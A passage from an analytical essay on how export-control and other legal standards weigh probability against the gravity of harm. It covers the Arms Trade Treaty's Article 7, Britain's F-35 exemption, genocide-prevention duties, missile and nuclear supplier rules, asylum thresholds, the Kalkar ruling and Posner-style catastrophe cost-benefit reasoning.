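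Mitigation also works differently in the two sales. If human rights training lowered the chance of an unlawful killing from 60% to 45%, a state with a 50% threshold could sell the vehicles. A state using balancing could sell the missiles only if mitigation reduced the risk more than tenfold, to below 0.01%.

Whether balancing allows the missile sale depends heavily on an estimate that would be hard to defend. If the true chance of an attack on the cities is 0.005%, the average loss is 50 lives and the sale should go ahead. No official has records of thousands of similar missile sales that would let them tell 0.1% from 0.005%. The Swiss reading avoids this difficulty, since everyone can agree that the chance is below one half, but it does so by treating a million deaths the same as one.

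Clapham's objection applies only to the sale of the patrol vehicles, which balancing permits by setting the person killed against the people saved. In the missile sale, balancing protects people whom the fixed threshold would leave exposed. A state that accepts his objection could therefore refuse any export that fails either test, and the word "encompasses" in the Swiss and Liechtenstein declarations allows this. The state would then refuse both sales, and would also have to refuse the rifles to the threatened minority unless it made an exception for genocide.

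### Britain and the F-35

Britain's suspension of arms licences to Israel in September 2024 is an unusually well-documented example of balancing. The fullest public account is the High Court's review of the decision, *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (Males and Steyn, 2025). The foreign secretary had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with humanitarian law in Gaza, and that there was therefore a clear risk that it might use British equipment in serious violations. He called this "the only conclusion available to him". On 2 September the business secretary suspended the licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza, but exempted parts for the F-35 fighter jet unless exporters could identify them as going to Israel.

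Eight partner countries build and maintain the F-35 together. Britain is the second-largest supplier of parts, after the United States, and the only supplier of many of them. The parts go to assembly lines in the United States, Italy and Japan and to a shared pool of spares. Israel, a customer of the programme, can draw on the pool, so it may receive British parts that Britain did not send there directly.

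The defence secretary advised that Britain could not withhold its F-35 parts from Israel without disrupting the whole programme. Even a brief suspension would have "a profound impact on international peace and security" and would undermine American confidence in Britain and NATO. Without enough F-35s in a war, NATO might not win control of the air and could then face a long land campaign with many more casualties.

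Britain's own licensing criteria make no exception for a security gain. Officials told the business secretary that he could apply the criteria to the F-35 parts or depart from them, because the 2021 statement that introduced the criteria allowed for "specific measures" in specific cases. He departed from them but maintained that exempting the parts was consistent with Britain's international obligations. For the Arms Trade Treaty, that claim relied on the balancing reading.

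The Palestinian human rights organisation Al-Haq challenged the exemption, arguing that Article 7 forbids any transfer that is more likely than not to result in serious violations. The government replied that the article calls for balancing, and that the danger to peace from a suspension outweighed the possible misuse of the parts. It described that danger as immediate and the misuse as uncertain, and added that Israel did not depend on F-35s to continue the war.

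On 30 June 2025 Males and Steyn refused Al-Haq permission to bring its claim. They did not decide which reading of Article 7 is correct. Parliament has not made the treaty part of British law, and they held that a British court could not rule on it in this case.

Al-Haq also argued that ministers had examined in detail what would happen if Britain suspended supply of the parts, but had not estimated how likely or how grave the violations in Gaza would be if supply continued. Males and Steyn accepted that even the secret evidence contained no such estimate beyond the finding of a clear risk. They still found the process rational, because the business secretary could reasonably think that no estimate would have raised the risks of exporting enough to override the consequences of suspension.

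The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal on 12 November 2025. Dingemans (2025) wrote the judgment in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade*, and the other two judges agreed. He held that ministers were entitled to take the view that the need to supply the parts "would always outweigh" any risks on the other side. Another appeal judge, Andrews, had earlier put the point more narrowly, saying that the government had not claimed that nothing could ever outweigh the risks of suspension, only that the answer in this case was obvious without a more detailed estimate.

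### Who estimates the security gain

It can be sensible to weigh a harm against a benefit without measuring both. In the patrol vehicle example, the supplier doesn't need to know whether the chance of an unlawful killing is 40% or 80%, because the harm is limited to one death and 500 people would be saved. The published judgments do not show that ministers set a limit on the harm in Gaza, and the ministers' own finding about Israel's conduct was not limited to isolated incidents. Their better argument was that withholding British parts would make little difference to the war, which is an argument about how much risk the exports add. For a civilization-scale harm, the probability can't be ignored, because nobody can say that a security gain would outweigh the loss of most of humanity regardless of its probability.

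The estimate of the security gain received much less scrutiny than the estimate of the harm. It came from the defence secretary, whose armed forces rely on the F-35. Males and Steyn recorded that Al-Haq "cannot and does not challenge" it. Special advocates, who represent a claimant's interests in hearings that exclude the claimant, saw the secret evidence and conceded that Britain could not unilaterally keep its parts from Israel. This concession about how the programme works does not establish how much danger a suspension would have caused.

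According to the Oxford commentary, the treaty requires more evidence for the gain than for the harm. Under Article 7, states must assess whether the arms "would" contribute to peace and security but only whether they "could" be used for violations. Casey-Maslen and colleagues take "would" to require a high probability, and say "even a firm conviction without evidence" is not enough. The British government could be confident that suspending the parts would disrupt the programme. But whether the disruption would lead to deaths depended on a war that might never happen, so it is too simple to contrast an immediate danger with an uncertain misuse.

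Some of the claimed gain may not belong in the balance. Since the wording changed in 2013, the contribution to peace has to come from the arms themselves. Parts that keep NATO's jets flying clearly qualify. American confidence in Britain is harder to include, because it depends on how Washington would react to a British decision, not on what the parts do. Males and Steyn noted that a court interpreting Article 7 would have to decide how much weight to give such wider effects, but they did not decide the question themselves.

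In the 2019 case about Saudi Arabia, the Court of Appeal required ministers to consider past violations when they applied the clear-risk test. In 2024 ministers did so, found a clear risk, and set the test aside for the F-35 parts. The judges asked only whether that decision was rational, and Dingemans held that it is for the executive to decide whether national security should outweigh its own finding about Israel. Review is often as narrow elsewhere. According to the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation, many courts and tribunals that can hear challenges to arms exports may consider only whether a decision was lawful and reasonable.

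Balancing therefore gives the exporting government control of both estimates. Casey-Maslen and colleagues call this a potential weakness in a treaty meant to reduce human suffering. A fixed threshold has a similar problem, since the government still estimates the risk. Canada's treatment of Saudi Arabia shows how a government can keep that estimate low. But outsiders can more easily check an estimate of harm, because UN investigators, journalists and campaigners can often document what a buyer's forces have done. They can rarely check a secret assessment of what an alliance would lose. A state that wants to rely on balancing could at least publish the size of the gain it claims and the largest harm it considered, and have both reviewed by someone outside the ministry that wants the export.

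## How other legal standards treat rarer and graver harm

Under the balancing reading of Article 7, a graver harm can justify refusal at a lower probability, while the fixed-threshold reading requires the same probability for every harm. Lawmakers and judges elsewhere have faced the same choice with genocide, nuclear weapons, reactor accidents and the return of refugees to their persecutors, and some of them have specified how probability and gravity should combine. The law often acts on a lower probability when the harm is worse, but usually by requiring care, an assessment or a permit, and only occasionally by requiring refusal.

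### Knowledge of atrocities in Article 6(3)

The Arms Trade Treaty itself seems wrong to require more certainty for graver harm. An overriding risk of torture is enough to block an export under Article 7, but Article 6(3) bans a transfer only if the state has "knowledge" that the arms would be used for genocide or other atrocities.

If an official puts the chance that a consignment of rifles will serve a genocide at 60%, many governments would deny that this amounts to knowledge, so Article 6(3) would not stop the sale. The official would still have to consider it under Article 7, because genocide is also a serious violation of human rights law, and on the Swiss reading the state would have to refuse. If the chance were 30%, the Swiss reading would allow the sale, just as it would for a 30% chance of torture. The treaty therefore never expressly requires a lower probability for a worse crime.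 For the worst crimes it adds an absolute prohibition, but sets a high threshold for applying it. States may have accepted an absolute rule only because they expected it to apply rarely.

Governments disagree about what counts as knowledge. In discussions at the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation, some participants wanted "actual" knowledge as a minimum. Others argued for "constructive" knowledge, which includes what a state should have known, because a state will rarely be certain. According to the working group, most governments that answered its questionnaire apply the constructive standard. The Red Cross goes a little further. In *Article 6.3* (2022), a presentation by legal advisers in its Arms and Conduct of Hostilities Unit, it takes the view that a state must refuse if it has "substantial grounds to believe" that the weapons would serve one of these crimes.

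Constructive knowledge mainly affects which evidence counts against the state. Control Arms would have officials gather everything reasonably available to "the state as a whole", including diplomatic, military and intelligence reports. A trade ministry could not then plead ignorance of a planned massacre that its country's military attaché had reported. But if all those files support only a 20% chance of a massacre, the state has constructive knowledge of a 20% risk and still doesn't know that the arms would be used in one. The Red Cross wording may also lower the required probability, since a person can have substantial grounds for believing something that turns out to be false. The Red Cross supports its position with a judgment about a different duty, to prevent genocide.

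### The duty to prevent genocide

Bosnia and Herzegovina sued Serbia over the war of the 1990s at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states. The relevant part of the case concerned Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men in July 1995. The ICJ (2007) had to decide whether the authorities in Belgrade, who supported those forces with money and arms, were complicit in the genocide, and whether they had failed to prevent it.

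Complicity required full knowledge. The Bosnian Serb commanders decided to kill the men of Srebrenica shortly before doing so, and did most of the killing between 13 and 16 July 1995. Nobody could show conclusively that Belgrade had learned of the decision in time, so the judges found by eleven votes to four that Serbia was not complicit, according to the ICJ's summary of the judgment.

The duty to prevent requires much less. It arises as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a "serious risk" that someone will commit genocide. The judges thought that Serbia's leaders could hardly have been unaware of that risk once the Bosnian Serb army had decided to take the enclave. They knew of the deep hatred in the region, and on 14 July a European Union negotiator, Carl Bildt, had pressed President Milošević to arrange Red Cross access to the prisoners. Serbia did nothing, and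 the judges held by twelve votes to three that it had breached its duty.

The massacre and the evidence were the same on both questions, so the gravity of the harm cannot explain the different thresholds. According to the ICJ, the thresholds differ because an accomplice has actively helped the killers, while a state that fails to prevent genocide has only omitted to act. The duty to prevent requires a state to use all means reasonably available to it, which depend on its distance from the events and its links with the people responsible. The state does not have to succeed, but it cannot excuse inaction by proving that its own efforts would have failed, partly because several states acting together might have succeeded.

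This standard is difficult to use as a model for catastrophic risk for two reasons. The ICJ did not say how probable a "serious risk" must be, and it also used the terms "serious danger" and "grave risk" without distinguishing them. It also held that a state breaches the duty only if genocide actually takes place, so a government that ignores a serious risk and is lucky has not breached it. Survivors of a genocide can still go to court, although Bosnia received only a declaration in its favour on this point, because the judges could not conclude that Serbian efforts would have averted the massacre. A civilization-scale harm might leave no court, so for a duty to prevent one, someone would need to be able to establish a breach before the harm occurred.

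The ICJ also declined to lay down a general rule for other duties of prevention, but its standard applies to arms exports where genocide is the danger. According to the ATT working group, a state must stop authorising transfers, and must try to halt those under way, once it is or should be aware of a serious danger of genocide in which the arms would be used. Genocide therefore need not be certain, but the wording still requires a link between the particular arms and the crime.

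*Business as Usual* (Ghazale, 2025) tries to establish the missing knowledge using the ICJ's emergency orders in South Africa's pending case against Israel. In 2024 the ICJ found that Palestinians in Gaza had plausible rights under the Genocide Convention and that those rights faced a "real and imminent risk" of irreparable harm. Ghazale argues that no exporting state can now claim ignorance, and that these findings, together with evidence from UN bodies and campaigning groups, can satisfy Article 6(3). The claim about ignorance is stronger than the claim about Article 6(3). The orders are good grounds for reassessing a licence, but the judges were deciding whether to protect the claimed rights during the case, and did not estimate how likely genocide was.

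A lower threshold can also apply to less serious crimes. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to "ensure respect" for the laws of war. The working group cites a Red Cross interpretation under which a state must not transfer weapons if it expects, based on the facts or past patterns, that the recipient will use them to violate the conventions. This rule covers every violation of the conventions, including ones far less serious than genocide.

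### Presumptions of refusal for missiles and nuclear goods

Governments treat the goods that go into weapons of mass destruction differently. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement whose members apply common guidelines to exports of missiles and the equipment for making them. Its most sensitive items, called Category I, include complete rockets and drones able to carry a 500-kilogram payload for 300 kilometres. The guidelines set a "strong presumption to deny" any transfer of these items, "regardless of their purpose".

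A supplier must therefore refuse by default when a country wants a rocket to launch weather satellites. It may make exceptions only rarely, and when it does, it must obtain binding promises from the buyer's government about the rocket's use and resale. It must also take responsibility itself for every step needed to keep the rocket to its stated purpose. For factories that make Category I items, the guidelines allow no exceptions "until further notice".

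The presumption also covers less sensitive items on the MTCR list, and any missile whether listed or not, if the government judges from "all available, persuasive information" that the buyer intends to use them to deliver weapons of mass destruction. In these cases officials have to judge the particular buyer's intentions, as they do for an ordinary arms licence. For the rocket, they don't have to do so unless someone asks for an exception.

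Suppose three of every hundred countries that buy a large rocket for their space programme would turn it into a nuclear missile, and officials cannot tell which three. At a 3% risk, a "more likely than not" test would allow each sale, and most versions of the clear-risk test probably would too. The presumption of denial stops nearly all of the hundred sales. It would also stop a sale to a buyer whose own risk was one in ten thousand, unless that buyer qualified for an exception. Governments have in effect judged the whole class of goods in advance, and the licensing official applies that judgment without estimating the probability for each sale.

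This approach depends on knowing which goods are dangerous and why. Nobody disputes what a nuclear warhead would do to a city, or that a long-range missile could carry one there. A list of this kind can therefore deal with uncertainty about the buyer's intentions, but it helps less when experts disagree about whether the product could cause the harm.

The list is also an imperfect measure of danger, because the guidelines exclude manned aircraft even though a bomber can deliver a nuclear weapon as well as a missile can. That exclusion has become important for drones. In July 2020 the first Trump administration decided to treat some large drones that fly no faster than 800 kilometres an hour as belonging to the less sensitive category, which freed them from the presumption of denial. President Biden kept that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile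 Technology Control Regime Changes*. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, reported that in January 2025 Biden also loosened the rules on Category I missiles, drones and space rockets for certain partners with strong export controls.

On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further and announced that it would review exports of certain drones as though they were fighter aircraft, and so without the presumption, according to CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*. CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants more radical reform and regards the targeted spread of American missiles and drones as part of the solution to today's security problems. An American official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* gave a commercial reason for the change, saying that the United States would become the leading supplier of drones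 instead of "ceding that space to Turkey and China".

There is a reasonable case for the change, because a large drone that returns to base after each flight has more in common with a fighter than with a ballistic missile. But it also shows how a presumption based on classification can disappear, since the government only had to reclassify the drones and did not have to show that any buyer had become less dangerous.

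### "Unacceptable risk" and goods on no list

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a voluntary group of 48 governments, has separate guidelines for dual-use goods such as machine tools and high-strength steel. A supplier should refuse an export if there is an "unacceptable risk" that someone will divert the goods to a nuclear explosive programme, to nuclear work outside international inspection, or to nuclear terrorism. The word "unacceptable" could let the threshold depend on the stakes. A one-in-fifty chance that a customer will resell a lathe to a bicycle factory is acceptable, but the same chance that the lathe will help to build a bomb may not be. The guidelines list factors to consider, such as the buyer's record of secret procurement and whether the goods suit their stated use, but they do not give a probability or explain how the acceptable level of risk should change with the harm.

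Under the group's guidelines, a supplier should authorise a transfer of reactors, enrichment plants or other goods made specially for nuclear use only if it is satisfied that the goods would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. This reverses the burden, which matters most when officials know very little. An official who cannot tell whether a buyer is dangerous will usually have to grant a licence under a clear-risk test, because no clear risk has emerged, but should refuse it under the nuclear guidelines, because the official is not yet satisfied.

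Most countries without nuclear weapons must also accept international inspection of all their nuclear activities before they can buy such goods. The group can waive this condition, as it did in 2008 for India, which has nuclear weapons and has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

No list can include everything useful for a weapon, so governments also control unlisted goods that they suspect are meant for one. Under the MTCR guidelines, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities have told it that the item "may be intended" for a missile that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. An exporter that is aware of such a purpose must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. EU law on dual-use goods has a similar rule, which also covers items intended for the weapons themselves.

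The words "may be intended" set a low threshold, which can be met without finding that the buyer probably wants a missile. The consequence of meeting it is also mild, because the exporter only has to apply for a licence, which officials may still grant after looking into the sale.

The United States defines the exporter's side of this duty more exactly. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules for dual-use goods, a company needs a licence for almost any item, listed or not, if it has "knowledge" that the item is meant for certain nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons work. Knowledge includes awareness of a "high probability" that a fact exists or an event will occur. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded what it knew or deliberately avoided finding out, so a furnace maker whose customer refuses to say where the furnace is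 going cannot protect itself by not asking again.

This definition is more useful than anything in Article 6(3) because it makes clear that a person can "know" something without being certain of it. But the threshold does not vary with the harm, since the same definition applies throughout the regulations, including to breaches unrelated to weapons of mass destruction. The government has a more flexible power for the gravest cases. It can tell a company that it needs a licence because there is an unacceptable risk that the goods will end up in a weapons programme, even if the company suspects nothing.

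### Low probabilities of disastrous harm

The clearest statement that gravity can make up for low probability comes from law on pollution and industrial accidents. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a set of articles on lawful activities in one country that could damage another. States have not turned the articles into a treaty. Article 2 includes among the relevant risks "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm" as well as a high probability of merely significant harm.

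In its commentary, the Commission explains that the "combined effect" of probability and magnitude sets the threshold. It describes a spectrum from very hazardous activities, which rarely cause harm but cause grave harm when they do, to activities that will probably cause lesser but still significant damage. The articles do not cover activities with only a very low probability of significant harm.

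One natural way to combine the probability and the amount of harm is to multiply them. Suppose an old dam has a 10% chance of flooding ten farms across the border, and a reactor has a one-in-10,000 chance of making 10,000 farms unusable. Each would ruin one farm on average, so under this method the articles would treat them alike. If the reactor could ruin only ten farms, its average damage would be a thousandth of a farm, and it would probably fall outside the articles. The Commission does not commit itself to multiplication, and it leaves open whether a *very* low probability of disaster would count, since Article 2 mentions only a low one.

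Once an activity is covered, the state where it takes place must assess the possible harm, require the operator to get permission in advance, and take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or at least minimise the risk. The International Law Commission holds that the greater the possible harm, the more care the state must take to prevent it. In a dispute, that state also carries the greater burden of proving that it complied. But the articles do not require it to refuse permission because the risk is high. Neighbouring countries have a right to take part in managing the risk but cannot veto the project.

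To explain this sliding scale of care, the Commission cites the dispute over the *Alabama*, a warship that a British shipyard built for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. The Confederacy used it to attack Union merchant ships. The United States argued that Britain should have shown "a diligence proportioned to the magnitude of the subject" in preventing such acts. Britain replied that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators seem to have accepted the American view. So the idea that a supplier country should take more care when more is at stake is much older than the modern arms treaties.

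The modern articles, however, would not cover a sale like that of the *Alabama*, because they apply only to the physical consequences of an activity and exclude harm that depends on a later policy decision. In the Commission's example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the danger that it will explode and damage a neighbouring country, but not the danger that its owner will use the weapons in a war. The articles are therefore a better model for a dangerous accident than for deliberate misuse by a buyer.

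The articles also partly address the problem of speculative harm. Whether a risk exists depends on what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so an operator's underestimate of the danger does not settle the question. A state must keep looking for dangers it has not yet recognised, though it generally does not bear the risk of consequences nobody could foresee. The Commission adds that a state may need to act out of "abundant caution" against serious or irreversible damage, even without full scientific certainty. But the articles give no method for choosing between two properly informed observers whose estimates differ by a factor of 100,000.

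### The 2025 climate opinion

In July 2025 the ICJ applied similar reasoning to greenhouse gases, in an advisory opinion on what international law requires of states. The academic blog Völkerrechtsblog quotes the central passage, in which the court says that whether a significant risk exists depends on both the probability or foreseeability of harm and its severity. The more probable and serious the harm, "the more demanding the required standard of conduct".

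The standard of conduct is the amount of care a state must take. The ICJ did not set a level of risk at which a state must forbid an activity. More care means regulating more strictly, assessing major new projects using the best available science, and sometimes notifying and consulting other states. Rich states must do more than poor ones. A state that meets these requirements may still allow some emissions.

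The ICJ's opinion gives states less room to disregard weak evidence than the export tests do. The court held that states should not refrain from or delay preventive action because of scientific uncertainty. It agreed with an earlier ruling by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that a state fails in its duty of care if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". If Britain's exclusion of "purely theoretical" risks covers every risk supported by theory alone, it would be hard to defend under that rule. But the judges were considering climate change, a danger that scientists have measured and modelled for decades. Their opinion does not establish that a single plausible argument that many other experts reject would call for equally expensive precautions.

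### What companies should address first

The United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) give more weight to severity than any of these rules. They are not binding, but they are the most widely accepted account of what companies owe to the people they affect. Under them, a company that cannot address all its human rights risks at once should start with the most severe ones and those that would become impossible to remedy if it waited. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects, and whether it can be put right. In its 2012 guide to the principles, the UN human rights office treats severity as the predominant factor and probability as secondary.

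Suppose a mining company finds a 90% chance that a contractor is underpaying overtime and a 3% chance that the guards at one of its mines will shoot protesters. Under the principles, the company should address the risk of shootings first, even though underpayment is far more likely, because a protester who is killed cannot be compensated.

This determines the order in which the company acts, and it should still deal with the overtime. Under the principles, the company should also act when a customer or supplier may cause the harm. It should first use whatever influence it has. If it has too little and cannot get more, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account any harm that would cause. The more severe the abuse, the less time the company should allow for change before it decides whether to leave.

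A chipmaker or an arms manufacturer could infer from the principles that a small chance of catastrophe should take priority over a large chance of a minor abuse. But the principles do not specify how likely a severe harm must be before a company should refuse a customer, and ranking risks by severity alone would put the worst imaginable disaster first, however unlikely it was.

### A one-in-ten chance of persecution

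Asylum law uses something like a numerical threshold. Luz Marina Cardoza-Fonseca came to the United States from Nicaragua in 1979 and overstayed her visa. Her brother had been tortured and imprisoned there for his political activities, and she feared that the government would interrogate her if she returned. An immigration judge rejected her asylum claim because she had not shown that persecution was more likely than not.

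In *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that the immigration judge had used the wrong test. A refugee needs only a "well-founded fear" of persecution, and a person can reasonably fear something that has less than an even chance of happening. The majority cited a refugee law scholar's example of a country where every tenth adult man is killed or sent to a remote labour camp. Anyone who escaped from that country would plainly have a well-founded fear of returning. The majority concluded that a 10% chance of being shot or tortured could be enough, but it did not make 10% the legal minimum.

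Winning on this point made Cardoza-Fonseca eligible for asylum, which the government could still refuse at its discretion. American law had a separate protection, which the government could not refuse, for people whose "life or freedom would be threatened" in the country they were being sent to. The Supreme Court had held three years earlier that this protection required the threat to be more likely than not.

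The same country used a threshold of about one in ten for a discretionary benefit and one above one half for a binding duty, although the harm under the binding duty was at least as grave. The wording explains part of the difference, because "would be threatened" implies a higher probability than "fear" does. But the Bosnian case followed a similar pattern, in which a finding of complicity required knowledge and a duty to make an effort required only a serious risk. In both, the law required a higher probability to impose the heavier consequence, and the gravity of the harm did not reverse that.

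European human rights law doesn't follow this pattern. A state may not deport anyone who faces a "real risk" of torture, even if it thinks torture probably won't happen, and the ban is absolute. In *Saadi v. Italy* (2008), Britain asked the European Court of Human Rights to require proof that torture was more likely than not if the person was a danger to national security. The judges refused because a heavier burden of proof would have weakened a protection that allows no balancing.

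Asylum and deportation cases concern one identifiable person, who may be tortured or killed if the state wrongly removes them. The state usually loses much less if it wrongly lets them stay. Judges can also compare the case with what has happened to others in the same country, as the example of every tenth man assumes. This makes a 10% risk meaningful in a way that a 10% chance of an unprecedented catastrophe may not be.

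### The reactor at Kalkar

German nuclear law comes closest to a test under which graver harm justifies refusal at a lower probability. In the 1970s a consortium was building a fast breeder reactor, which can produce more nuclear fuel than it uses, at Kalkar on the lower Rhine. A local farmer challenged its permit, and an administrative court asked the Federal Constitutional Court whether the Atomic Energy Act was a sufficient basis for licensing such a reactor. The Constitutional Court upheld the Act on 8 August 1978.

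They began with the state's duty to protect life and health. A reactor accident could be so serious that even a remote probability of one obliged the legislature to act. It had done so by allowing a permit only if the operator took the precautions that current science and technology showed to be necessary. If scientists considered a precaution necessary but engineers could not yet build it, the authorities had to refuse the permit.

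The judges did not require the state to eliminate the danger completely, reasoning that nobody can rule out every conceivable accident with certainty and that a rule demanding this would prevent the state from licensing almost any technology. It was enough if, by the standard of "practical reason", experts could rule out serious damage for all practical purposes. The remaining uncertainty, which German lawyers call residual risk, came from the limits of human knowledge, and the court held that all citizens had to bear it as a burden of living in society.

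Kalkar therefore sets two low thresholds. A remote probability of serious damage obliges the state to regulate, and the authorities must refuse the permit unless that probability is so small that they can disregard it in practice. The judgment does not put a number on either threshold. The second works much like the burden in the nuclear suppliers' guidelines, since the project can go ahead only after someone has shown that it is safe enough. For a product that might cause civilization-scale harm, this second threshold would be far stricter than any clear-risk test, because experts could not call a 1% chance of killing most of humanity excluded for practical purposes.

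Two features of the German case make it harder to apply to exports. Engineers could study how the reactor's pumps and control rods might fail and test many of the parts, even though this type of reactor was new, but for a speculative harm there is no agreed model of how the failure would happen. The authorities could also inspect the plant for as long as it ran, while an exporter has much less control over its goods once they have left the country.

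The court's reason for accepting residual risk is even harder to apply to exports. The court left the choice for or against nuclear power to an elected parliament and asked that parliament's own citizens to bear the remaining danger. Germans could vote to withdraw their consent, and the Kalkar reactor never operated before the project ended in 1991. Most of the people a civilization-scale harm would kill cannot vote in the country that grants the export licence.

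## Should the required probability fall as the harm grows?

There is a simple argument that it should. A supplier must refuse a sale if the expected harm it adds is greater than the good that refusal would forgo. The expected harm is the added risk multiplied by the severity, where added risk means the probability of the harm if the supplier sells, minus its probability if the supplier refuses. Refusal is therefore due when

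added risk × severity > forgone benefit

and dividing both sides by the severity gives

refusal threshold = forgone benefit ÷ severity.

Suppose a sale of rifles to a village guard would save 20 lives but might lead to a massacre of 100 people. The refusal threshold is 20 ÷ 100, or 20%. Now suppose an order of chips would save a million lives through better medicine but might lead to the deaths of all 8 billion people. The threshold is 1 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.0125%. The benefit is 50,000 times larger than in the first sale, but the harm is 80 million times larger, so the threshold is 1,600 times lower.

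This is the balancing reading of Article 7 expressed as a probability threshold. The threshold falls only if the harm grows faster than the benefit. If the chips would save a billion lives, the threshold would be 12.5%, not far below the one for the rifles.

The arithmetic is trivial, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Several of the premises are open to doubt.

### Posner's sums

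Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, applied the same ratio to asteroids, physics experiments and bioterrorism in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). He used it in reverse, dividing what a government spends each year on preventing a disaster by what the disaster would cost, to find the annual probability at which that spending would make sense. If experts think the true probability is much higher, the government should spend more. *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a review of the book, traces the method to a 1947 judgment by Learned Hand, who proposed that a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the expected damage.

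The United States was spending about $4 million a year on the danger from asteroids. Posner priced human extinction at $600 trillion by counting 6 billion deaths, doubling that number to include people who would never be born, and valuing each life at $50,000. Dividing the spending by this loss gives an implied probability of about 1 in 150 million a year, close to the actual estimates for an asteroid large enough to kill everyone. For a smaller asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, the implied probability is about 1 in 750 million, but the estimated probability is 1 in 250,000. Posner concluded that the government should spend more. In a 2005 talk reported by Reason, Posner compared the $2 billion a year spent on research against bioterrorism with the $1 quadrillion cost of a plague. The implied probability was 1 in 500,000, which Posner thought far too low.

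In the asteroid figures, the death of a quarter of humanity is, oddly, five times as costly as the death of everyone, because Posner values a life at $2 million in most cases but far less when the risk is below one in a million. Parson finds none of the reasons for this discount persuasive.

Cost-benefit calculations are least reliable when the expected benefits and losses are close. Posner estimated that a new particle collider at Brookhaven would be worth $400 million more than it cost, before counting a tiny risk that it would destroy the Earth. With that risk at 1 in 10 million a year, the expected loss was $500 million, so by this calculation the collider should not run. Parson notes that using an upper bound calculated by European physicists, 1 in 500 million a year, cuts the expected loss to $10 million and reverses the conclusion. With a slightly lower estimate of the scientific benefits,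 the collider would not be worth its cost even if it were perfectly safe. According to Healy's *Invading the Moon* (2004), Posner acknowledged that putting a price on very unlikely disasters is "essentially arbitrary".

That is a good reason to distrust any verdict that depends on a factor of two. It matters less for the smaller asteroid, where the estimated probability was about 3,000 times the implied probability.

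### Whether harms and benefits share a scale

To use the formula, the supplier must measure the harm and the benefit in the same unit. A chip sale might bring scientific knowledge, jobs and a stronger alliance, and it is not obvious how many lives a stronger alliance is worth.

The physicist Adrian Kent suggested a way to avoid some of this difficulty. The European physicists had called the Brookhaven collider safe because they put the risk of catastrophe at no more than 1 in 500 million a year, or 2 in 100 million over its ten-year life. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied the ten-year figure by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. This was only an upper bound, and the true risk may well have been zero. But Kent asked whether the authorities would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people,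 and thought they clearly would not. If so, the bound alone did not justify going ahead.

A licensing official can ask the same question without putting a dollar value on an alliance. If the chip order adds a 1-in-10,000 risk of death for each of 8 billion people, the expected toll is 800,000 deaths. Would the official approve the order if it were certain to kill 800,000 people? Anyone who can answer has compared the benefit with the harm, at least roughly.

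Kent includes losses that are harder to count: the rest of the living world, the record of human history, and future generations. A crude estimate is 10¹⁷ future people, assuming a population of 10 billion living hundred-year lives for another billion years. If the supplier counts them all equally, the threshold for the million-life chip order falls from 1.25 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 billion.

Even people who ignore future generations may think that the death of everyone is worse than 8 billion separate deaths. Kent quotes a published interview in which Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the first bomb test if the chance of destroying all life on Earth had been above three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so a chance of three in a million meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, fewer than the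 Second World War killed on an average day. If the figure was serious, Compton was far more cautious than the formula would require for a weapon that might shorten the war. But the physicist Hans Bethe told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had probably made the figure up.

### People who never agreed to the risk

Adding up lives also ignores who bears the risk. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in a repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman would cause an expected 0.9 deaths, and releasing the gas would cause ten. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still release the gas, to avoid sacrificing one person for the others. Clapham's objection to balancing under Article 7 is similar.

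Hansson proposes that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. If nothing could override it, nobody would be allowed to drive in a town where other people live. Requiring everyone's consent would be just as impractical, because each resident could veto every driver. But if any larger total benefit were enough to override the right, it would add nothing to a comparison of total benefits and risks. Hansson argues that a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, I may endanger you by driving because you may endanger me in the same way, and we both gain from being able to drive.

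For the chip order, this means it matters who gets the benefit. Suppose the added risk is 1 in 10,000. If the million lives saved are spread evenly over the world, each person gains a 1.25-in-10,000 chance of being saved, slightly more than the added chance of being killed. But if all the benefit goes to a country of 100 million people, each of them gains a 1% chance, while the other 7.9 billion people bear the risk and gain nothing. The formula permits both sales. Hansson's rule would forbid the second, unless those other people gained enough from other parts of the system.

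On this view, the number of victims matters less than in the formula. A person's claim not to face a 1-in-10,000 chance of death does not get stronger because billions of others face it too. But a risk that reaches everyone on Earth will almost always reach people who gain little from it, so Hansson's rule can require refusal at an even lower probability than the formula does.

Hansson also questions multiplying probabilities by deaths at all. The usual justification is that it works in the long run. If compulsory seat belts reduce the expected number of road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about a hundred more people really will survive each year, because luck evens out over many accidents. A nuclear war or an ecological collapse happens at most once, so luck can't even out over many cases.

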